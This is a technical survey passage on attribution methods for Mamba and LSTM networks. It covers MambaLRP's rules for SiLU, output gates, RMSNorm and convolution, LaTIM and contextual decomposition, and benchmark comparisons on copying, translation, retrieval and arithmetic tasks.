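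HypeNet also normalizes the query and key, which changes the result. Normalization is homogeneous of degree 0, so the extra terms for $q_t$ and $k_t$ sum to zero at each position, provided the linear maps have no biases and the stabilizer in the normalization is negligible. At this layer, each position's Gradient × Input total therefore equals its constant-parameter total without detaching. Scores for individual dimensions can still differ, so the two methods' position totals may differ again in lower layers. This follows from the equations; Chen and colleagues did not test attribution. It applies only to the recurrence, not to the output gate that follows.

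The attention layers in hybrid models need their own rule for the product of attention weights and values, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains.

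## The rest of the Mamba block: activation, output gate, normalisation and convolution

Holding the selection parameters constant makes Mamba's scan conserve relevance, but Gradient × Input also breaks conservation at the SiLU activations, the output gate and the normalization layer. The convolution already conserves relevance, apart from its bias, and gets a special rule only in image models.

### The SiLU activation

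SiLU multiplies its input by a gate computed from that same input, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. Its slope is $\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma'(x)$. Writing $\delta(y)$ for the derivative of the model's output with respect to $y$, Gradient × Input gives

$$R(x) = \delta(y)\,y + \delta(y)\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$$

The first term is $R(y)$, the relevance that arrived from above, and the second is the conservation residual. The table shows both for $\delta(y) = 1$.

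| $x$ | SiLU output | Residual $\sigma'(x)\,x^2$ | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.420 | +0.182 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.197 | −0.072 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.420 | 2.182 |
| 6 | 5.985 | 0.089 | 6.074 |

The factor $\sigma'(x)\,x^2$ is positive for any nonzero $x$, so the score is too high. For positive inputs it overstates the contribution, by 24% at $x = 2$. At $x = -2$ the unit contributes −0.238 but gets a score of +0.182, which has the wrong sign.

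Gradient × input has the wrong sign for every input below about −1.28, where SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278. Below that point the slope is negative, so multiplying it by a negative input gives a positive score even though SiLU's output is negative. The gradient gives the correct effect of a small change in $x$, but it is a poor measure of what $x$ contributed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair this by detaching the sigmoid:

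$$y = x\,[\sigma(x)]_{\text{cst}}$$

The slope is now $\sigma(x)$, so $R(x) = R(y)$ for every unit, just as LRP passes relevance unchanged through tanh. Signal-take-all and the half rule give the same result at SiLU because $x$ is both the signal and the gate's input, so both shares go to $x$ as long as the sigmoid passes its share on unchanged.

Their pseudocode computes the detached factor as SiLU$(x)$ divided by $x$, which is 0/0 when $x$ is zero. Computing the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$ directly avoids this. The DeepLIFT-style method of Kakati and Puhan uses the ratio of the change in $y$ to the change in $x$, both measured from a reference. If the reference value is zero, that ratio is also $\sigma(x)$, so the two rules are the same.

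### The output gate

The output gate multiplies the scan's output $z_A$ by $z_B = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Linear}(x))$. If the selection parameters and the sigmoids in the SiLUs are treated as constants, both factors are linear in the block's input, apart from biases. Gradient × Input therefore doubles the relevance. The half rule corrects this by detaching half of the product $z_A z_B$.

Detaching either the gate $z_B$ or the scan's output $z_A$ also makes the product linear. Suppose the scan's output at the last position is 0.8, of which an earlier token supplied 0.6 and the current token 0.2. The current token also sets the gate to 1.5, so their product is 1.2. Neither branch has a bias.

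| Treatment of the gate | Earlier token | Current token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| Half rule | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Gate detached | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Scan output detached | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Fall in output when the token is zero | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |

The half rule divides both Gradient × Input scores by two without changing their order. Detaching the gate reverses the order, because the current token no longer receives relevance for opening the gate. All three repairs conserve relevance.

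Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test detaching the scan's output, on the grounds that the scan is the branch that captures long-range dependencies. The block's equations give a stronger reason. If every block detached the scan's output, relevance could never move from one position to another, because the convolution is also in the scan branch, and the gate branch, normalization and residual connection each work on one position at a time. In a text classifier that reads the last position, the last token would receive all the relevance.

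### Normalization

Mamba models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root of its mean square $q$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ for stability:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + q}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} x_d^2$$

To find the sum of the Gradient × Input scores, multiply the input by a number $c$ and differentiate with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$. The numerator grows with $c$ and the denominator grows almost as fast, which leaves

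$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{q}{\epsilon + q}\right)\sum_i R(y_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + q}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $q = 1$, only 0.001% of the relevance remains. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the same equation for LayerNorm, with the variance in place of $q$ because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. They call the effect relevance collapse. If a block starts with a normalization layer, the relevance it passes back to its input sums to almost zero, however much the block contributed to the output.

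The individual scores are nonzero but sum to zero. For $x = (3, 4)$ and an output that adds the two normalized entries, $0.849 + 1.131 = 1.980$, Gradient × Input gives scores of 0.136 and −0.136, ignoring $\epsilon$. The larger entry gets the negative score even though it supplies more than half of the output.

Ali and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant. RMSNorm then only rescales each entry, so $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$, and the two entries in the example get relevances of 0.849 and 1.131. LayerNorm becomes a linear map with fixed weights, so LRP's usual rule for linear layers applies. Its learned shift is still a problem because, like a bias, it absorbs relevance.

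If the denominator is treated as a constant, a feature that makes the vector longer gets no negative score for shrinking all the other entries. Detaching a gate hides the gate's effect in the same way. Kakati and Puhan instead assign relevance to the shared scaling factor and pass it on to the inputs. Where both the scale and the centered vector have changed, they split the product equally between the two.

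### Convolution

The convolution in a Mamba block is linear with fixed weights, so Gradient × Input conserves relevance there except for the bias. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a different rule for the convolution in their image model to reduce noise, since gradients in deep networks can be erratic.

Let $c_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to output $z_j$. The generalized gamma rule enlarges the contributions that have the same sign as the output by a factor $1 + \gamma$, and then divides relevance in proportion:

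$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\tilde c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \tilde c_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad \tilde c_{ij} = \begin{cases}(1+\gamma)\,c_{ij} & \text{if } c_{ij} \text{ has the sign of } z_j\\ c_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule matters most when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −5.5, and the output has relevance 0.5. Without the rule, the inputs get relevance scores of 6 and −5.5. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the enlarged contributions are 7.5 and −5.5, which sum to 2, so the inputs get 1.875 and −1.375. These scores still add up to 0.5 but are much smaller in magnitude.

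At a very large $\gamma$, only contributions with the same sign as the output would receive relevance, and the heatmaps could become insensitive to the later layers, as with the $z^+$ rule. At $\gamma = 0.25$, opposing contributions still receive relevance of the opposite sign.

The original gamma rule enlarges positive weights rather than positive contributions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) uses this form in its account of LRP. It works when the inputs are never negative, as after ReLU, but otherwise it can make the attribution worse. For example, inputs of −1 and −2 with weights 3 and −2 give contributions of −3 and 4 and an output of 1. With $\gamma = 0.25$, enlarging the positive weight changes the contributions to −3.75 and 4, which sum to only 0.25, so a relevance of 1 splits into −15 and 16. The generalized rule splits it into −1.5 and 2.5. Inputs to Mamba's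 convolution come from a linear layer and can have either sign, so the generalized rule is the appropriate one.

On Vision Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried the rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ in every combination of the input projections, output projections and convolutions. On ImageNet images, $\Delta A^F$ was 4.684 without the rule and 4.196 with it in all three. Using it in the convolutions alone gave the best result, 4.715, which is less than 1% above the score without it. They saw no discernible improvement on language models and left the rule out there.

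The gain can be much larger on a different image model. Kakati and Puhan adapted MambaLRP to VMamba, and on 1,000 tuning images $\Delta A^F$ was 1.89 with $\gamma = 0$ and 3.85 with $\gamma = 0.25$. Convolutions in the downsampling layers between VMamba's stages may account for some of the difference, but the published results don't separate the effects of different layers. Anyone who applies MambaLRP to a new image model should therefore tune $\gamma$ again.

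### The assembled algorithm

Ali and colleagues had already shown for Transformers that one can get LRP scores by adding detach operations to the model's code and running ordinary Gradient × Input. MambaLRP works the same way. For a language model, the procedure is:

```
silu_lrp(a):
    return a * detach(sigmoid(a))

layer(x):                               # one vector per position
    v = scale * x / detach(rms(x))      # normalization
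    u = silu_lrp(conv(linear_1(v)))     # input to the scan
    m = silu_lrp(linear_2(v))           # output gate
    step, B, C = selection(u)
    A_t, B_t = discretize(step, A, B)
    y = scan(detach(A_t), detach(B_t), detach(C), u)
    z = y * m
    return x + linear_3(0.5 * z + 0.5 * detach(z))

explain(tokens, c):
    e = embed(tokens)
    f = logit of class c after all layers
    G = gradient of f with respect to e
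    for each token t:
        R[t] = sum over d of e[t, d] * G[t, d]
```

Any normalization before the output layer needs the same detached denominator. The forward values are identical to the original model's, so the first test of an implementation is that its predictions don't change. For an image model, one can write the gamma rule the same way. Let $\tilde z_j$ be the sum of the enlarged contributions $\tilde c_{ij}$. Replacing the convolution's output with $\tilde z_j\,[z_j / \tilde z_j]_{\text{cst}}$ keeps its value, and Gradient × Input then produces the gamma rule's scores.

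If the code runs the scan in a compiled kernel that computes $A_t$ and $B_t$ internally, one has to detach the step size, $\tilde B_t$ and $C_t$ before passing them to the kernel.

The scores sum to the logit only if nothing absorbs relevance between the output and the input. On the smaller VMamba model, Kakati and Puhan measured a median gap between the total relevance and the logit of 31% for MambaLRP and 82% for Gradient × Input. On the larger model, the gaps were 19% and 86%. They attribute the gap in MambaLRP to the shifts in LayerNorm and the biases in the feed-forward blocks. Vision Mamba, the image model in the original MambaLRP tests, has neither.

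#### Running time and memory

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues timed the methods on Mamba-130M, running short professional biographies one at a time on a single A100 GPU. The fast kernels in the table are compiled GPU code for the scan.

| Method | Seconds without fast kernels | Seconds with fast kernels |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.43 | 0.031 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.76 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 22.8 | 0.97 |
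| SmoothGrad, 30 samples | 23.0 | 0.98 |

MambaLRP takes less time than Gradient × Input because the backward pass skips the detached paths. This saves 42% of the time without the fast kernels but only 9% with them. Integrated gradients with 30 steps take about 30 times as long as Gradient × Input. With 500 steps, they would take more than six minutes per text without the fast kernels, or about 17 seconds with them.

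The order is reversed on VMamba. Kakati and Puhan measured 0.056 seconds per image for MambaLRP and 0.027 for Gradient × Input on the smaller model. The gamma rule needs extra computation at each convolution, which probably explains part of the difference in time. Peak memory was 0.20 GB for MambaLRP and 0.15 GB for Gradient × Input.

Memory is a greater constraint for long texts. Like any method based on a backward pass, MambaLRP has to store values from the forward pass, and the amount grows with the length of the input. In a step-by-step scan through a layer with 1,536 channels, 16 state entries per channel and 4 bytes per number, $A_t$ and $B_t$ each take 98 KB per token. Together they take about 1.6 GB per layer for a text of 8,192 tokens. Detaching $A_t$ and $C_t$ removes the need to store the states $h_t$, which the backward pass would use only to compute gradients for those two parameters.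 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest gradient checkpointing, which discards some stored values and recomputes them during the backward pass, but this increases running time.

Lee and Millan Arias apply LRP without changing the model's code. Their software attaches an LRP rule to each basic tensor operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, and works through the graph of operations that PyTorch records. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba. Coverage means only that a rule exists for the operation. Their faithfulness tests used image networks and Transformers, not Mamba. A generic tool that halved relevance at every product would also halve it at each step of the scan, diluting early tokens as the half rule does in an LSTM.

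### What happens when one rule is missing

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the rules one at a time and repeated the deletion test, using a Mamba language model on SST-2 film reviews and Vision Mamba on ImageNet. The table also includes their separate test of detaching the gate.

| Version | $\Delta A^F$, SST-2 | $\Delta A^F$, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
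| No gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate detached instead of half rule | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No scan rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

They conclude that all three rules are essential, but the evidence for the SiLU rule is weak. Leaving it out makes results about 2% worse on each dataset, compared with 13% to 15% for the gate rule, and they report no confidence intervals. A small effect is plausible because the residual is at most 0.44 in size and shrinks for large inputs.

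The scan rule matters far more than the others, but the size of the drop on ImageNet is hard to interpret. A simpler LRP baseline in the same paper, which used the normalization rule but no rule for the scan, the gate or SiLU, scored 2.548. Applying the SiLU and gate rules without the scan rule therefore gave a much worse result than applying none of the three. The paper doesn't explain why. Errors from different parts of the block may partly cancel in the baseline, as the errors from $A_t$ and $B_t$ do within the scan, and correcting only some parts may remove that cancellation.

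The row with the detached gate fits the theory least well. Detaching the gate conserves relevance, whereas using no gate rule doubles it at every block. Yet the version with no gate rule scored 9% and 12% higher on the two datasets.

A likely reason is that the deletion test depends only on the order of the scores, and doubling disturbs that order only through the residual connections. Detaching the gate gets the balance with the residual connection right but gives the gate no credit, which changes the order inside the block. The deletion test may also favor rules that credit the gate, because zeroing a token removes its effect on the gate as well as its content, and the fall in the output includes both.

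Conservation therefore helps find where a method goes wrong, but, as with the LSTM's gates, it is a weak guide to fixing it. Kakati and Puhan measured how much the choice among conserving rules matters in VMamba's three-factor product of step size, $\tilde B_t$ and input. They tried two alternatives, both of which conserved the total exactly. Changing the order in which they grouped the factors barely affected the ranking of pixels, with rank correlations of at least 0.995. Giving each joint effect to the factor that changed last lowered the correlation to between 0.83 and 0.85.

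Conservation checks can also miss programming errors. Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in their own code. One of them, a wrong SiLU derivative for units with the same value in the input and the reference, left the totals matching. The researchers caught it only by checking that the method approaches the ordinary gradient as the reference approaches the input.

Evidence that doesn't depend on deletion tests comes from Transformers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rules for normalization, activation functions and multiplicative gates, and treats attention weights as constants. The paper compares the resulting scores with activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. On 100 pairs of prompts that required the model to name the right person, the scores for the feed-forward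 blocks of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for the usual gradient approximation.

GPT-2 has no gated feed-forward blocks, so that figure supports the rules for activation and normalization more than it supports the half rule. The method also beat the gradient approximation on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whose feed-forward blocks are gated, but the comparison changed all the rules at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses the half rule for gated feed-forward blocks.

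### Why the half rule can work here and not in an LSTM

On standard LSTMs, the half rule did almost no better than random scores because it halves the relevance of a stored value at every token. Mamba's recurrence is entirely inside the scan, where the coefficients are treated as constants. The half rule applies only once per block, at the gate after the scan. It halves the relevance of a token 10 positions back and a token 1,000 positions back equally, so it adds no bias against distant tokens within a block.

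The half of the relevance that goes to the gate can also reach earlier tokens. The gate's input is the vector at its own position, which in every block except the lowest already contains information from earlier positions. Scans in the lower blocks can carry the relevance back to those positions.

Whether the half rule gives each factor an equal share also depends on how the products nest. In a stack of ten blocks without residual connections, normalization or biases, each block multiplies two linear functions of the block below, so the output is a product of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ factors from the input, or a sum of such products. Halving the relevance at each block gives every factor $1/1{,}024$ of it, the same share that the Shapley value and integrated gradients with a zero baseline assign. But along an LSTM's memory, the half rule leaves a candidate with far less than its equal share.

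Residual connections make the match less exact. Suppose the upper block multiplies a factor from the residual connection by a product that the lower block computed from two other factors. The half rule then gives the first factor a larger share than either of the other two. If this happens in block after block, the factors form a long chain, and those from the lowest block get the smallest shares. Depth could then dilute relevance as time does in an LSTM, though only once per block. Comparing the half rule with equal shares on models of different depths would show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

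## Splitting the forward pass into token contributions

A forward decomposition starts at the input, splits every internal state into parts that belong to different tokens, and reads off each part's share of the output at the end, whereas LRP works backward from the output. If all gates are constants and each activation function scales its input by a constant, the network is linear and both directions give the same scores. The methods in this section give different scores from LRP because they treat gates or activations differently.

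### Contextual decomposition of an LSTM

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, choose a phrase, which can be a single word or several consecutive words, and split both states of the LSTM:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts hold what the phrase contributed alone, and the $\gamma$ parts hold everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. After the last word, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output weights gives the phrase's score for each class.

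A gate applies a sigmoid to a sum, so the method has to divide the sigmoid's output among the terms of that sum. It does this by averaging over orders, as the Shapley value does. For a tanh of two terms, the share of the first is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The shares always sum to the activation's true value. Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first in every order because this gave them better results.

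The forget gate is now a sum of four shares, and multiplying it by the split memory produces cross terms. For a word inside the phrase, the method assigns them as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta^f_t &= \big[L(U_f x_t) + L(W_f\beta_{t-1}) + L(b_f)\big] \odot \beta^c_{t-1}\\
\gamma^f_t &= L(W_f\gamma_{t-1}) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

For a word outside the phrase, the term with $L(U_f x_t)$ moves to the second line. The input gate works the same way, except that the product of its bias share and the candidate's bias share goes to $\gamma$. Murdoch and colleagues don't split the output gate because doing so brought no improvement.

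To see the effect of this in the review where "but" shuts the forget gate, suppose the gate's bias is 5, which keeps the gate at 0.99. "But" lowers the gate's input by 7.2, which brings the gate down to 0.10. The bias's share of the gate's value is then 0.99, and the share of "but" is −0.89. The memory holds 1.0 from the praise, and "but" writes nothing to it. The table gives each phrase's part of the memory just after "but" under three rules.

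| Phrase | Original rule | Generalized rule | With-and-without rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "but" | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Praise through "but" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the original rule, "but" scores zero, as it does in LRP with signal-take-all. However, the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of its two parts is −0.89, which is exactly the effect of "but" on the praise. A sum of LRP scores can't reveal this interaction. The drawback is that the word scores no longer sum to the output, even though $\beta$ and $\gamma$ do for any one phrase.

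### The generalized version and its critics

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, treat the assignment of cross terms as a choice. Once the current word is grouped with the phrase or the rest, the forget gate has three shares and the memory has two, so their product has six terms. The input gate and the candidate have three shares each, so their product has nine. The original rule assigns 5 of these 15 terms to the phrase.

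Their main variant also credits the phrase with the product of its own content and the part of a gate that other words control. They argue that a verb's form depends on its subject, but that the words in between determine when this information should be used. With this change, the phrase's memory is multiplied by the whole forget gate, so the rule at that product becomes signal-take-all. The "generalized" column above shows this variant, in which the interaction between the praise and "but" disappears. The choice of terms determines whether a phrase score describes the phrase alone or the phrase as gated by its context.

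In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object that even the original scores depend on the context, because the formula for $L(y_1)$ contains $y_2$. If a phrase adds 1 to the input of a tanh and the other words add nothing, its share is 0.76. If the other words add 3, its share is 0.38. They replace this share with the difference between the activation with and without the phrase, averaged over surrounding words drawn from a language model, and treat products the same way. The last column of the table applies their rule to the actual sentence, without the averaging, and gives "but" a score of −0.89, the same as removing it would. Like occlusion, this rule counts an interaction for both words involved.

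*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) attributes some of the error in contextual decomposition to how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions. The numbers in the table differ for the same reason.

Token contributions also depend on how biases are handled. If a tanh has a bias and a token term that are both 2, putting the bias first gives the bias 0.96 and the token 0.04, while averaging over all orders gives each 0.50. Jumelet and colleagues use all orders. When they removed the interactions with biases, the remaining scores predicted the right verb in simple sentences with a singular subject 69.7% of the time, compared with 7.7% when the bias went first.

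### What the phrase scores revealed

Murdoch and colleagues tested their method, contextual decomposition, on an LSTM that classified film reviews with 87.2% accuracy. They looked for phrases that make up one to two thirds of a review and that human labels mark as having the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, Gradient × Input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases.

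This test favors a method that ignores context, because the labels describe each phrase in isolation. If a later "but" erased most of the praise from memory, a score near zero for the praise would describe the prediction correctly but fail the test. The negation experiment suits the method's purpose better. Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole, as in the example with "but". The resulting interaction scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", while occlusion's scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. Jumelet and colleagues regret that the comparison left out LRP, which Arras and colleagues later tested alongside contextual decomposition.

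Jumelet and colleagues studied a two-layer LSTM language model that had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". They read the model's choice from parts of the logit. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs.

| Subject | Noun in between | Full model | Subject's part only | Biases' part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
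| singular | plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| plural | singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| plural | plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The biases alone nearly always favor a singular verb, and the model needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural one. Frequency in the training text doesn't explain this default, since the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common. The model had a similar default for "he" over "she". LRP would also leave this relevance on the biases, but it would look like a leak there, while in this decomposition it shows the model's default. The evidence is still indirect, because it comes from part of a logit and not from running the model without the other words.

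Each phrase needs its own decomposed pass through the text. A 20-word sentence takes 20 passes to score every word and 210 to score every run of consecutive words, whereas LRP scores every word for one output with one forward and one backward pass. Decomposition has the advantage when there are many outputs, because one pass gives a word's contribution to the output for every word in the vocabulary at every later position, while LRP needs a new backward pass for each output.

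### LaTIM for Mamba

Mamba's scan is easier to split because it is linear once the selection parameters are fixed. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, describe the scan as an implicit attention matrix. In one channel, the input at position $s$ contributes to the output at position $t$ with weight $M_{ts} = C_t\big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} A_k\big)B_s$.

LaTIM, the method of Pitorro and Treviso, extends this from the scan to the whole block. It computes a vector $T_t(x_j)$, the contribution of position $j$ to the block's output at position $t$:

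1. The convolution spreads position $j$ over a few later positions $s$. LaTIM tracks its part $a_{s\leftarrow j}$ of each convolution output.
2. It applies SiLU to each part separately: $u_{s\leftarrow j} = \mathrm{SiLU}(a_{s\leftarrow j})$.
3. It sums over the positions that the token reached: $y_{t\leftarrow j} = \sum_s M_{ts}\,u_{s\leftarrow j}$, plus the skip term where $s = t$.
4. It multiplies by the actual output gate and applies the last linear layer: $T_t(x_j) = \mathrm{Linear}(m_t \odot y_{t\leftarrow j})$.

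LaTIM gives the gate $m_t$ no share, so it applies signal-take-all where MambaLRP uses the half rule. In Mamba-2, where a group normalization follows the gate, LaTIM fixes the normalization's scale at its observed value and drops its offset, which belongs to no token.

Only item 2 is an approximation of the block's output, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to one convolution output, the true value is $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) = 0.73$, but the separate values sum to $2.86 - 0.24 = 2.62$. Pitorro and Treviso also tried Taylor expansions around zero, which had larger errors. Fixing the sigmoid at its observed value, as MambaLRP does, would be exact without retraining. The two tokens' contributions would then be 2.19 and −1.46, which sum to 0.73.

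They instead removed the SiLU activation from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, which reduced the decomposition error to zero, and continued its pretraining. After fine-tuning for translation, the model scored 83.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, against 83.4 for the original. The word alignments from LaTIM were about as accurate in both models, so the error from SiLU has little effect on them.

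To turn each vector into a score, LaTIM offers three options. The $\ell_2$ version takes the vector's length. ALTI, adapted from Transformers, measures how much of the output's size disappears without the contribution:

$$\big[\lVert y_t\rVert_1 - \lVert y_t - T_t(x_j)\rVert_1\big]_+$$

Here $y_t$ is the block's output, and the method rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens contribute $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, ALTI assigns a score of 1 to the first and 0 to the second, even though the vectors' lengths are 3.16 and 1.41. ALTI-Logit projects the contributions onto the predicted token's output weights and adds them up over the layers, so only this version can give a negative score.

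### Copying, translation and retrieval

In the copying experiment, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good map should link each copied token to its source, so they counted links on the three main diagonals as correct. In the table, AUC is the chance that a correct link ranks above an incorrect one, and AP is average precision.

| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 AP | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 AP |
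|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Implicit attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| LaTIM ($\ell_2$) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

MambaLRP's AUC is below the 0.5 expected from random scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. MambaLRP may have given some true sources negative relevance, which would rank them last. The diagonals are also an assumption about how the model copies, and Pitorro and Treviso found that both models had learned to read from slightly shifted positions.

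For translation, they fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters and compared the maps with reference word alignments, using the alignment error rate (lower is better). The table shows results for Mamba-1, with the smaller model first.

| Method | German–English, gold standard | German–English, automatic reference | French–English, automatic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP, whole model | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
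| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit), whole model | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Implicit attention, best layer | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| LaTIM ($\ell_2$), best layer | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.48 |

Among the whole-model methods, MambaLRP did best in all six comparisons. LaTIM's lead comes from single layers, and reporting the best of up to 48 layers gives it an advantage that MambaLRP doesn't have. On the gold-standard alignments, the lead is only 0.03 to 0.04. Agreement with a reference alignment is also not the same as faithfulness, since a model can predict a word partly from the translation it has generated so far.

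The retrieval experiments used LaTIM to examine failures of pretrained Mamba-2 models. With one passkey in 1,024 tokens, accuracy was at least 99%. With four keys, it fell to between 28% and 60%, depending on the model. In one failure, the model gave the number for a different key. LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers, whereas the implicit attention map also highlighted words such as "mentioned".

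The models did better when the right key came first. With four keys, the 1.4-billion-parameter model found the right one 64.4% of the time when it came first and 31.8% when it came later. The paper's main text has this backwards, since only the appendix's version fits the overall accuracy of 39.6%. In another task, which asked for the most frequent words, LaTIM's scores for a repeated word dropped after its first few occurrences. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this drop explains why the models miscount. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it by changing the model's states.

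### Forward and backward methods compared

| Method | Treated as constant | Score of a phrase | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on an LSTM, signal-take-all | all gates | sum of word scores | one backward pass per output |
| Contextual decomposition | output gate | computed separately, so interactions show | one forward pass per phrase |
| MambaLRP | selection parameters, SiLU's sigmoid, normalization | sum of token scores | one backward pass per output |
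| LaTIM | selection parameters, output gate, normalization | size of the summed vectors | one forward pass, plus all pairs of positions |

LaTIM therefore leaves out a token's effect on the selection parameters, as MambaLRP does. Taking a longer phrase doesn't help, because the selection parameters stay the same whichever phrase is chosen. The norm of a phrase's summed contributions can differ from the sum of their norms, but only because the contributions point in different directions. Contextual decomposition avoids the omission by splitting the gates themselves.

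The Mamba methods also explain different things. Kakati and Puhan categorize MambaLRP as explaining a class logit and LaTIM as explaining interactions between tokens. Above the first layer, LaTIM's "token $j$" is the vector at position $j$, which already contains information from earlier tokens. A layer's map can therefore show which positions the model used without showing which input words the information came from.

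Pitorro and Treviso give no running times, but the equations show roughly how much memory and computation their method needs. A text of 1,024 tokens has 524,800 pairs of positions in each layer. In a model with vectors of 1,024 numbers, storing every $T_t(x_j)$ at 4 bytes per number takes 2.1 GB per layer, or about 103 GB for 48 layers. Keeping only one score per pair reduces this to 2.1 MB per layer, although the program still has to compute each vector. To explain a single prediction on a long text, a backward pass takes much less computation. To map a whole translation, LaTIM needs one forward pass, whereas MambaLRP needs a backward pass for every word the model produced.

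## Tests of attribution on LSTMs

Most of the controlled tests of attribution on LSTMs date from 2017 to 2019. The networks were small, with one to about 150 hidden units. Researchers checked the attribution scores against arithmetic with known answers, against the effect of removing words, and against texts in which they could guess where the evidence was.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

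In the arithmetic test that Arras and colleagues published in 2019, each step of a sequence is a pair of numbers. At two random steps, the first number is nonzero and the second is zero. At all other steps, the first is zero and the second is nonzero. The network must take the two nonzero first numbers, $n_a$ and then $n_b$, and compute either $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$, ignoring the rest. The correct scores are therefore $n_a$ for the earlier step, $n_b$ (for addition) or $-n_b$ (for subtraction) for the later one, and zero for all others.

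Each LSTM had one memory cell and an output layer without a bias, for 17 parameters in all. The researchers trained 50 networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and computed attribution scores on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Every network solved its task almost perfectly, so errors in the scores come from the attribution method.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the number it belongs to, then the share of all relevance (in absolute value) assigned to the two relevant steps. All figures are percentages averaged over the 50 networks.

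| Method | Add: first | Add: second | Add: share | Subtract: first | Subtract: second | Subtract: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100 | 100 | 100 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Half rule | 29 | 51 | 54 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
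| Absolute-value proportional | 7 | 12 | 18 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional | 1 | 10 | 18 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods pass the addition test, but only signal-take-all and Gradient × Input also pass the subtraction test. On subtraction, the two proportional rules do no better than spreading relevance evenly over all steps, which would put about 15% of it on two steps out of 13 or 14.

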